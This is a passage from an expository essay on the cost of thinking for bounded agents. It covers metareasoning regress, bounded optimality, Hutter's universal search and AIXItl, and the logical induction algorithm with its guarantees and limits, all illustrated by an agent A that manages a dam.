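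The formula ignores the way one computation can prepare for another. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) gives the fuller definition, in which the agent carries out c and then continues optimally, but describes this value as generally intractable to compute. Russell and Wefald used two simplifying assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single steps of thought rather than whole sequences. Under the single-step assumption, it values each step as if it were the last before acting. They also treated the cost of time as separate from the value of the act, and subtracted it. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists the further assumption that the agent knows what each act will lead to and is unsure only how good that outcome is.

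The single-step assumption can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the risky setting pays 12 only if two separate calculations give the same answer, both yes or both no, and each calculation costs 1. After either calculation alone, the chance of success is still one half, so A values one calculation at −1 and acts at once. But doing both would raise the expected result from 6 to 8.5 at a cost of 2, a net gain of 0.5.

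Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), show that the assumption is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the assumption by treating thinking as a decision process of its own. The states are the agent's beliefs, and the moves are computations, each of which carries a penalty. When the agent stops thinking, it receives the expected value of the best act. In the example, A would do both calculations if it followed the solution to this process, but finding that solution also takes computation.

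### When the cost of thinking is uncertain too

So far A has known how much computation its calculation takes. Suppose instead that it takes 1 or 4 units with equal chance, perhaps because A doesn't yet know how many channels it must include. A could count them first.

| What A does | Result if the cost is 1 | Result if the cost is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without calculating | 6 | 6 | 6 |
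| Always calculates | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Counts the channels, then calculates only if the cost is 1 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.75, minus the price of counting |

A is indifferent between always thinking and never thinking, but it does better than either if finding out how long the calculation will take reduces its payoff by less than 0.75. To work this out, A needs a second-level model of how long its own calculation will take, in addition to its model of the gates and the water.

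The loss from counting may also be uncertain. If it is 0.25 or 1.25 with equal chance, the average loss is 0.75, and A is again indifferent between always counting and never counting. If A learned the loss first, it would get 6.5 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 6.25 before subtracting the loss from this extra check. A could also check the size of that loss first, and so on without end.

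The most A could gain from a check that took no time falls from 2.5 to 0.75 to 0.25 in this example. It can never rise from one level to the next as long as using time never benefits A in itself, because learning how much A would lose by spending time on a check cannot be worth more than getting the check without that loss. A may therefore lose very little by ignoring the higher levels. But to use this fact to decide where to stop, A must work out how small the gains are, which also takes time.

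### Fixing the top level or learning a rule

The simplest way to end the regress is for A's builders to fix the top level. For example, they could have A always count the channels, without first calculating whether counting is worthwhile. If counting reduces A's payoff by 0.5 on average, this rule yields 6.25, slightly more than acting at once.

Adding levels of metareasoning can easily make performance worse. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that the number of states and possible moves grows at each higher level. If the underlying reasoner is already good, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. A limited amount of metareasoning can still do better than either.

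A could also learn a stopping rule from experience. Suppose the calculation reduces A's payoff by 1 in small storms and by 4 in large ones. After enough storms, A can adopt the rule "calculate only in small storms" and earn almost 6.75 each time, since it already knows the size of the storm. A does the reasoning behind the rule in advance and reuses the result in many decisions. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* takes this approach by training a model to adapt its reasoning to the problem. However, a learned rule may fail in cases unlike those it was learned from. If somebody adds channels to the network, A may start calculations that are no longer worthwhile, because the rule doesn't include a step for reconsidering.

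### A list of options that includes every way of thinking

The regress also appears in economic models. Economists often explain a poor choice by saying that finding a better one would have taken too much thought, but then assume that the agent used the best possible procedure for deciding. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) asks why an agent that cannot find the best act should be able to find the best procedure.

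He imagines a choice between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. It could, for example, try to find out, or buy a book of algorithms that would help.

Lipman's solution uses two operations. One takes a list of options and returns everything the agent is uncertain of about them. The other takes those uncertainties and returns every option the agent has for reducing them. Applying both operations repeatedly makes the list grow from acts to procedures for choosing an act, then to procedures for choosing a procedure. A fixed point is a list that has stopped growing, so it already contains every way the agent has to reduce its uncertainty about anything on the list.

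Combining all the finite levels does not usually produce a fixed point. A procedure could run a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on forever. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so the combined list lacks it, and adding it brings new uncertainties. Lipman therefore continues the construction beyond the finite levels. He proves that the list eventually stops growing if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can investigate with one computation.

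The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions: every computation has finitely many possible results and concerns finitely many uncertainties, and the number of steps is limited. A seems to meet these conditions, since it has finite memory and only a minute for each decision.

The economist, not the agent, works through the levels in order to build a complete model. In that model, the agent has an initial impression of every option and takes the one that seems best. A's options would include acting now, doing the calculation and counting the channels. A counts if its impression is that counting costs 0.5, but not if its impression is that counting costs 1.

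Lipman's theorem therefore removes the apparent contradiction in the economists' models, but it doesn't determine how long A should think. The proof shows that a complete list exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes the agent's impressions as given, even if they are badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure on the list can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

### How hard it is to choose what to think about

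Finding the best plan can take far too long even with a single level of metareasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for three kinds of choice in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003).

One question is how to divide thinking time between separate problems. In one example, a newspaper must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m., and a computer can improve on the default routes if it has time. The newspaper knows exactly how much it will save for any amount of computing on each city. An extra hour can change the whole plan. With five hours, the best total saving is 2.5, from spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it is 4, from spending all six on the remaining city.

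Conitzer and Sandholm show that this problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from uneven returns. If each extra hour on a city saved less than the hour before, the problem could be solved in polynomial time, but many algorithms have a set-up phase that brings no improvement. Their proof does not rule out methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small.

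An agent must also decide which acts to evaluate before choosing one. Suppose a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at different sites but has time for only some of the tests that would tell it where to dig. Finding the best first test is NP-hard, even if the robot can test each site only once and every final value is −1, 0 or 1.

The hardest of the three problems is choosing a series of tests to find out what situation the agent is in. Suppose a robot comes to a gap in the floor that could be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by going down a staircase and 1 by jumping over a hole, but either move destroys it if it has misjudged the gap. With time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building. With time for two, it should begin by dropping an object and listening for it to land, which gives an expected utility of 5/12 instead of 1/3. A robot that chose each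 test as if it were the last would miss this, because it would begin by checking for a building.

This problem is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to each test. In general it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers widely believe that some of those problems are harder than any in NP.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm suggest looking for approximations and easier special cases, and they do not offer the results as an argument against metareasoning. But a builder cannot assume that the layer of reasoning that controls A's thinking will take little computation.

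### Judging the program instead of the decision

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), conclude that perfect metareasoning is the wrong goal. An agent that finds the ideal sequence of computations for each decision must spend time finding it, and that search is often harder than the decision itself. They propose judging the whole program by its results. If V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in environment E, then a bounded-optimal agent runs

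> the program l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run.

A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power 67 million programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess on that machine, counting games lost on time. That program may contain several levels of metareasoning or none. The regress does not arise, because V already includes the effect of every delay, whatever caused it.

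They construct such programs for a machine that sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes. The machine has a set of reading procedures, and slower ones are more accurate. If it knows when the next letter will arrive, it should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If there is a fixed penalty for each second, it should run the procedure whose accuracy minus time penalty is highest.

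If the deadline is uncertain, it can help to run several procedures in turn and keep the best answer so far. Suppose a quick procedure takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.4, a slow one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.8, and the deadline is the arrival of the next letter, which is equally likely at any time in the next 10 seconds. The quick procedure alone yields 0.32 on average and the slow one 0.40. Running both, quick one first, yields 0.44. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, which had 40 procedures to choose from, the best sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single procedure on the same hardware when letters arrived at a rate of six a minute.

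The machine can also learn its procedures and estimate their quality from experience. If each learned procedure is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.03 of the optimum. This guarantee for the learned stopping rule holds only for letters of the kind the machine learned from.

A less demanding standard lets a program use a faster machine than the programs it is compared with. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well at any deadline as the best program designed for that deadline does on the original machine. The factor of four covers the time spent on shorter runs and cases where the deadline falls just after a power of two.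 The program still needs a signal to stop, such as a warning that the next letter has arrived.

Bounded optimality leaves the builder to find the best program, and V does not count the computation that search takes. This is reasonable when a company designs a sorting machine once and runs it for years. But when A chooses its own successor, A is the builder, and comparing programs leaves it less time for the gates. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve beyond simple agents like theirs. They add that a learning agent whose program is too small may have no stable best design and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete.

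### Predicting one's own thinking time

Suppose A has 60 seconds and wants to know whether it can finish a full search of gate schedules. It spends 8 seconds running a timing model, which predicts that the search will take 55 seconds. The search alone would have fitted into the 60 seconds, but with the prediction A needs 63. The time limit applies to the whole decision, including the time A spends predicting how long the search will take.

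A cannot obtain this figure by simulating the whole decision step by step. The simulation would be part of the decision, so it would have to simulate itself. If simulating a step takes at least as long as carrying it out, simulating the whole decision takes at least as long as the decision, which leaves no time for anything else. The trick behind a quine solves the corresponding problem for program length, but not for running time, because expanding the stored description and running the result takes time.

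A therefore needs a shortcut, such as a rule of thumb based on the number of channels, but no shortcut can be right about every program. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any prediction method that always gives an answer, there is a program that applies the method to its own code and then stops only after running for more steps than the method predicted.

A can avoid the problem by making its prediction come true. If it has a clock like the Gödel machine's, it can decide to act when the clock reaches 60 seconds. This works best with an anytime algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever it is interrupted and improves it given more time. A then knows when it will have an answer, but is uncertain how good the answer will be.

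A must still divide the minute between planning its search and carrying it out. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* analyses this trade-off, in which planning takes time but can make the remaining time more productive. Suppose A can examine 10 schedules a second without planning, and each second of planning raises this rate by one. After t seconds of planning, it can examine (60 − t)(10 + t) schedules in the remaining time. That is 600 with no planning, 1,225 with 25 seconds of planning, and none if A plans for the whole minute. To find the best value of t, A has to know how much planning helps, and finding that out also uses part of the minute.

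### The fastest program for every well-defined problem

With no limit on set-up time, a program can search for good ways of thinking and use the best one it finds. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a program M that does this for any problem with a precise specification, such as a slow program that solves it. Given an input x, M runs three processes side by side:

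- The first gets 10 per cent of the computing time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that some program p gives the same answers as the specification and takes at most t(x) steps. It adds each such program to a list, along with its time bound.
- The second also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the time bounds of the listed programs for the input x and keeps track of the lowest.
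- The third gets the remaining 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest known bound for 1 step, then restarts with the best program at that point for 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

For every program p that the formal system can prove correct, with a provable time bound t, Hutter shows that

> time taken by M on x ≤ 5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

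The factor of 5 comes mostly from restarting. The final run may last almost twice as long as necessary, and the earlier runs together take about as long as the final one. That makes a factor of 4, which becomes 5 because this process has only 80 per cent of the computing time.

The numbers c and d depend on p but not on x, so c matters less as the inputs get harder. Hutter gives the example of multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The usual method takes about 2n³ steps, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one whose number of steps grows only as n²·⁸¹. On large enough matrices, a copy of M built from the usual method would match Strassen's to within a factor of 5, even if it was built without his method. The same is true for any faster method that the formal system can prove correct and fast, even one nobody has discovered.

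"Large enough" means extremely large here because of the constants c and d. The constant c is about 40 · 2ᴸ⁺¹ · L², where L is the length in bits of the proof about p. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The constant d is 40 · 2ᵏ, where k is the combined length of the program and its time bound. If M solves many cases of the same problem, it can resume its search through the proofs where it left off, so it needs the c steps only once, but that is still far too many to run.

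M also excludes any program without a proof. This restriction is necessary because, as Manuel Blum showed, some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones.

M is correct if the formal system proves only truths, but the system cannot prove that M is correct. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that such a proof would let the system prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. M therefore can never put a copy of itself on its own list. The Löbian obstacle prevents A from approving a copy of itself for the same reason.

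M does no metareasoning about how to divide its time, since Hutter fixed the shares in advance. This stops the regress at the top level, but it adds an enormous constant to M's running time.

### AIXItl

Hutter applied a similar idea to agents. His theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can calculate those expectations, so *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps for each decision.

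Each of these programs proposes an action and gives it a rating, which is its estimate of the future reward. To stop programs from winning with inflated ratings, AIXItl accepts a program only with a proof that it never rates itself above its true expected reward, as AIXI would calculate it. It works as follows:

1. Before its first decision, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length P and keeps those that prove some program never overrates itself.
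2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. A program that has not finished by then gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action with the highest rating, observes what happens and returns to step 3.

AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a proof of length at most P. Since these ratings are provably not inflated, a high rating is good evidence for the action. But set-up takes on the order of P² · 2ᴾ steps, and each decision takes on the order of 2ˡ · t. With 100-bit programs and a limit of one second each, a single decision could take about 10³⁰ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Hutter considers a direct implementation possible only for toy problems, at best.

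He also acknowledges limits that a faster computer would not remove. A program may choose well but be unable to justify a high rating in the time available, or there may be no short enough proof that its rating is honest. Because a different program can win at each decision, one may have to continue a strategy that another began, as if a new player took over a chess game halfway through.

Hutter suggests that some programs could prove, each time they rate themselves, that the rating is not too high. He thinks it would be easy to prove that such a program never overrates itself, because its code shows that it always checks. This seems too optimistic if the program may use proofs of any length in AIXItl's own formal system. The system would then have to infer that a rating is not too high from the fact that this is provable, and by Löb's theorem it cannot do so in general. If the program accepts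 proofs only up to a fixed length, a proof that it never overrates itself can exist, but P has to be large enough to include that proof, and the set-up time roughly doubles with each extra bit.

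## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities to unproved statements

Hutter's algorithms act only on what they can prove, and so do the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Levine observes that such a program either proves the statement it needs within its budget or doesn't. It treats an unproved statement the same way whether it is very likely true or very likely false. But A will often have to decide about B before it can prove anything useful, and a probability would then help it decide.

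*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and these can become accurate long before proofs are found. If the probabilities only had to be right eventually, a simple program would be enough. It could give every sentence probability 0, work through all possible proofs, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem would end up with probability 1, but until then the probabilities would be worthless.

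*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had already introduced a simple test for such algorithms. The algorithm assigns a probability to the sentence "the first digit of this number is 1" for each number in a sequence whose terms are too large to calculate. In many fast-growing sequences, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1, a regularity known as Benford's law. The algorithm passes if its probabilities approach 0.301.

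### A market in sentences

The theory divides time into days. Each day, a program called the deductive process adds theorems to a list. For instance, the list on day n could contain every sentence that PA proves in at most n characters. Another program, the market, sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n.

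A trader is a program that decides which sentences to buy or sell shares in, and how many, based on the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make it jump from buying to selling.

A trader can profit without judging which sentences are true. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy the first, sell the second and keep the 10 cents, whatever φ means. A trader can therefore contribute a single piece of logical knowledge and ignore everything else. This is an advantage over ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which, as *Embedded Agency* points out, each hypothesis has to assign a probability to every observation.

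On any given day, there are many ways of labelling every sentence true or false that are still plausible, in the sense that they make all the listed theorems true and treat "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Each plausible labelling gives the trader's holdings a value, which is its cash plus $1 for every true share it owns and minus $1 for every true share it has sold. The central definitions are:

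A trader exploits a market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all plausible assignments of truth values, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. At first, the shares could plausibly be worthless. Once the sentence appears on the list of theorems, each share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The market is therefore not a logical inductor.

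A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every plausible labelling makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The criterion adapts an old argument for the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient person is completely safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only from bookmakers with limited computing time and a limit on what they can lose. *Market-based Architectures in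 RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat the market because prices already reflect the available information.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates a growing number of traders and sets prices at which those traders, as a group, gain almost nothing.

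The logical inductor begins by listing all the efficient traders, including many useless ones. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stops the program whenever it exceeds the time the polynomial allows.

A budgeter then limits what each trader can lose. Suppose a trader has a budget of $1 and has already lost 70 cents in one plausible labelling. It now places an order that would lose another 60 cents in the same labelling. The budgeter halves the order, so the trader can lose only its remaining 30 cents. If a trader stays within its budget, the budgeter leaves its orders unchanged. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader would need, so the algorithm uses a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, another with $3, and so on.

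The trading firm combines all these copies into a single trader by multiplying the orders of trader k with a budget of b dollars by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adding up the results. For example, it carries out 1/32 of each order from trader 3 with a budget of $2. Trader k joins only on day k, which keeps each day's work finite. With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than $2.

Finally, the market maker sets the day's prices by working out how the firm would respond to them. Suppose the firm has only two traders, both trading on a single sentence. At a price of p, one orders 0.6 − p shares and the other 0.6 − 2p, where a negative number means selling. Their combined order is 1.2 − 3p, which is zero when p is 0.4. At that price, one trader buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so the firm makes no net trade and cannot make a profit.

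A trader's orders for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the others, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. One rule for adjusting them adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares the firm orders at the current prices, then replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares only if they cost $1 and sells them only if they cost nothing, so it cannot gain however the sentences turn out.

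Traders must respond continuously to prices so that some set of prices balances their orders. If a trader bought a share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at 0.5 or above, no price would balance its orders. Continuity also lets an inductor set reasonable prices for sentences about its own prices, including paradoxical sentences.

The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the market maker searches for fractions close enough to it to keep the firm's gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain over all days is then less than $1. Suppose some efficient trader exploited these prices. A copy of it with a large enough budget would exploit them too, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, minus at most $2 lost by all the others. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits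 the prices.

### A bet on the digits of pi

Let the nth sentence be "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(3, 3) is 61 but Ack(4, 4) has too many digits for anyone to write down. The sentences are short, but no trader has time to calculate the digits. The example needs the Ackermann function because a program can calculate the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n. If the sentences were about those digits, a trader could buy shares in exactly the true ones, and the prices would approach 1 for the sevens and 0 for the other digits.

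Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is always 0.2. A trader sells one share for 20 cents and waits until the deductive process has settled the sentence. It gains 20 cents if the digit is not a 7 and loses 80 cents if it is. Then it repeats this with the current sentence. If one digit in ten is a 7, then 1,000 sales gain $180 on the 900 false sentences and lose $80 on the 100 true ones, which puts the trader $100 ahead. The trader exploits the market because its profit keeps growing while its losses are limited. The losses are limited because it never has more than one unsettled share and an early run of sevens can put it behind only for a while.

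So a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 0.2. The seller can sell at that price only while other traders in the firm are buying, because the market maker balances the orders. Those buyers lose 10 cents a share on average and have limited budgets. As their money runs out, the price that balances the orders falls. Another trader sells at any price above 0.101, so the price cannot stay above that level either. Traders that buy below 0.099 stop the price from staying too low. The price therefore approaches 0.1.

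The general theorem needs the sentences to look random to the traders. More precisely, suppose the deductive process eventually settles every sentence, and in any endless selection that an efficient method can pick out, even by using the market's prices, a proportion p of the sentences is true. Then

> Pₙ(φₙ) → p as n grows.

The probability of each sentence stays near p only while the inductor can't yet work out whether the sentence is true. Once the deductive process proves or disproves it, the probability goes to 1 or 0.

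### What else the criterion guarantees

Most of the other theorems are proved in the same way, by assuming that the prices have some lasting defect and describing a trader that would exploit it. For example, if the price of φ kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6. The price of every sentence φ must therefore converge to a limit, written P∞(φ).

These limits obey the ordinary laws of probability:

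The probability that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic (PA) assigns to a sentence φ converges to a limit, written P∞(φ). If PA proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1, and if PA refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

An older algorithm of Demski's also has coherent limits. The main attraction of logical induction is what happens earlier. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, all of which are theorems, then

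> Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows,

even if the proofs are enormously long. Suppose that B always opens gate 1, 2 or 3, but that PA cannot prove this for all forecasts at once. For any particular forecast, PA can prove it by running B. If running B on the nth forecast takes 2ⁿ days, the proof for forecast 50 arrives after more than a quadrillion days. A logical inductor must nevertheless come to give the nth case a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

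A logical inductor also learns how sentences are related. It may be unable to predict which of three gates B will open on the nth forecast, but its prices for the three must eventually add up to about 1. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices must eventually add up to about 3. Individual prices may change as new theorems arrive, but the total stays close to 3.

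A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are true. Suppose that one unpredictable digit of pi decides the truth of the first sentence in a list, another decides the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence whose digit is still unknown, but at least 90 per cent of the first 111 sentences will turn out the same way, so these prices will look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result. If an inductor gives prices near 0.8 infinitely often to sentences that will eventually be settled, and the proportion of true ones among them approaches a limit, then that limit is about 0.8. If the proportion doesn't approach a limit, it still keeps returning to about 0.8.

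If PA can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 and end up with an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1 because PA never refutes the sentence.

These results lead to an interesting view of consistency. Recall that Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", and that by Friedman's theorem its proofs cannot be very short when n is large. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows,

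> Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1 as n grows.

An inductor can thus come to trust PA for very long proofs without waiting for a proof that this is safe. It doesn't become certain that PA is consistent at every length, since PA cannot prove this. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If an efficient program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the probability the inductor assigns to "the nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

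Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logic. They designed the algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important. Another of the properties is that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim confirmed should become certain of the claim. No computable method with coherent limits can have that property. For example, an inductor finds no proof of a contradiction in PA at any length, but it never becomes certain that PA is consistent.

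### No guarantee for any particular day

All the theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0. Two logical inductors can therefore give completely different prices for the first trillion days, and the criterion gives no basis for preferring either.

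This matters a great deal to A. Suppose B keeps the dam safe on every forecast except one. An inductor's price for "B is safe on forecast n" must approach 1 as n grows, but the theorem doesn't require the price to be low for the forecast where B fails. This was Payor's worry about using logical inductors to approve successors.

The particular algorithm does limit its mistakes, but the limit is too high to be useful. Because the firm gains less than $1 and the copies lose at most $2 between them, the gains of trader number k with budget b are always less than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If the trader that sells shares in the pi sentences is number 20 on the list and needs a budget of $10, it could gain up to about $3.2 billion. At a gain of 10 cents a share, the price could stay at 0.2 for 32 billion sales before the trader reached that limit. The trader also waits for each sentence to be settled before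 selling another share, so even its fourth sale might have to wait for the Ack(4, 4)th digit of pi. A trader that recognised a more complicated pattern would probably be much further down the list. Other weights could improve these figures, but the proof gives no reason to expect quick learning.

No clever programming can provide a general deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this as follows:

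1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem.
2. To find out whether φ is a theorem, one could search for a proof while also checking the price of φ after the deadlines for margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.
3. If φ is a theorem, the search will find a proof. If it isn't, its price approaches a limit below 1, so it will eventually miss one of the deadlines.
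4. This procedure would decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. No program can do that.

Good deadlines may still be possible for restricted kinds of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to calculate each day's prices and how many days it needs to learn, but leave the details for later work.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's runtime "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical model rather than a practical tool. They do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries prices. The algorithm is slow because the market maker finds its prices by trying one list after another. For 100 sentences with prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists, and finer prices may be needed. For each list it tries, the market maker checks the firm's gains under every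 labelling of the sentences as true or false, and 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ labellings.

The construction also works with a smaller class of traders, such as those that run in linear time. Simulating these traders takes less computation, but the guarantee against exploitation then covers only them, and the market's prices may not reflect patterns that take longer to recognise.

### Changing a reasoner's mind with true statements

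A logical inductor's prices on any given day are computable but usually not coherent. Over time they converge to coherent probabilities that no program can compute. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a similar conflict in theories that assign probabilities to scientific hypotheses. The language used to express these hypotheses should include at least arithmetic, and the probabilities should be computable so that people can use them. Mercier and colleagues show that several natural proposals give probabilities that cannot even be defined in arithmetic. The most natural way of weakening the assumptions makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

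A reasoner could instead have computable, coherent probabilities from the start and update them by Bayes' rule whenever it sees a proof. In *All mathematicians are trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can then push the reasoner's probability for a statement up and down as far and as often as they like, while showing it only valid proofs.

Suppose the reasoner gives statement A a probability of 1/2. The troll looks for a theorem B that the reasoner considers at most 50 per cent likely if A is true, and then presents a proof of "if A, then B". The reasoner must rule out every case in which A is true and B is false. If B had a probability of exactly 1/2 given A, this removes half of the cases in which A is true and none in which A is false. The odds on A fall from 1:1 to 1:2, so its probability falls to 1/3. Repeating the trick takes it to 1/5, then 1/9,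 and so on towards 0. To push the probability back up, the troll does the same with "not A".

The troll can always find a suitable theorem. Otherwise, the reasoner would give every theorem a probability above 1/2 given A, and by coherence it would give every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating these probabilities, but no program can do that for theories like PA.

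Predicting what the troll will do does not help. In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski considers a reasoner that can also predict the order in which the troll presents proofs. This reasoner must give up computability or coherence, or make predictions too weak for it to become certain of consistent patterns.

Sam Eisenstat constructed a simple prior that cannot be manipulated like this and that converges to a coherent distribution, as *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports. When his reasoner is shown a statement, it takes into account both that the statement is true and that it was shown this particular one. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* describes an attempt to extend the method to theories with infinitely many axioms.

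A logical inductor is also immune to endless manipulation, as a comment on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* notes, although it is not exactly a Bayesian reasoner. For any computable deductive process, the probability it assigns to each sentence converges, whatever order the theorems come in. A troll who chooses that order might still cause large swings at first, since the convergence theorem does not limit how many times a probability can swing before it settles.

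### What logical induction leaves open

One of the four remaining problems that Garrabrant and colleagues list is that a logical inductor cannot direct its computation toward particular sentences. It does no metareasoning and goes through its traders in a fixed order, so A cannot make it concentrate on whether B is safe. A later design, the bounded rational inductive agent, uses a related market to make decisions and gives each decision to the highest-bidding trader, but it does not provide a way to choose which sentences an inductor works on.

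A logical inductor may also give unreasonable answers to questions about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has a proof, any conclusion follows logically from its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem guaranteeing that an inductor's prices from before the proof would give sensible answers. The conditional probability of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ. Once PA refutes ψ, both prices approach 0, and their ratio may be unreasonable. A faces this difficulty whenever it asks what would happen if it opened a gate that its code will leave shut. Much of the later work on decisions is about this problem.

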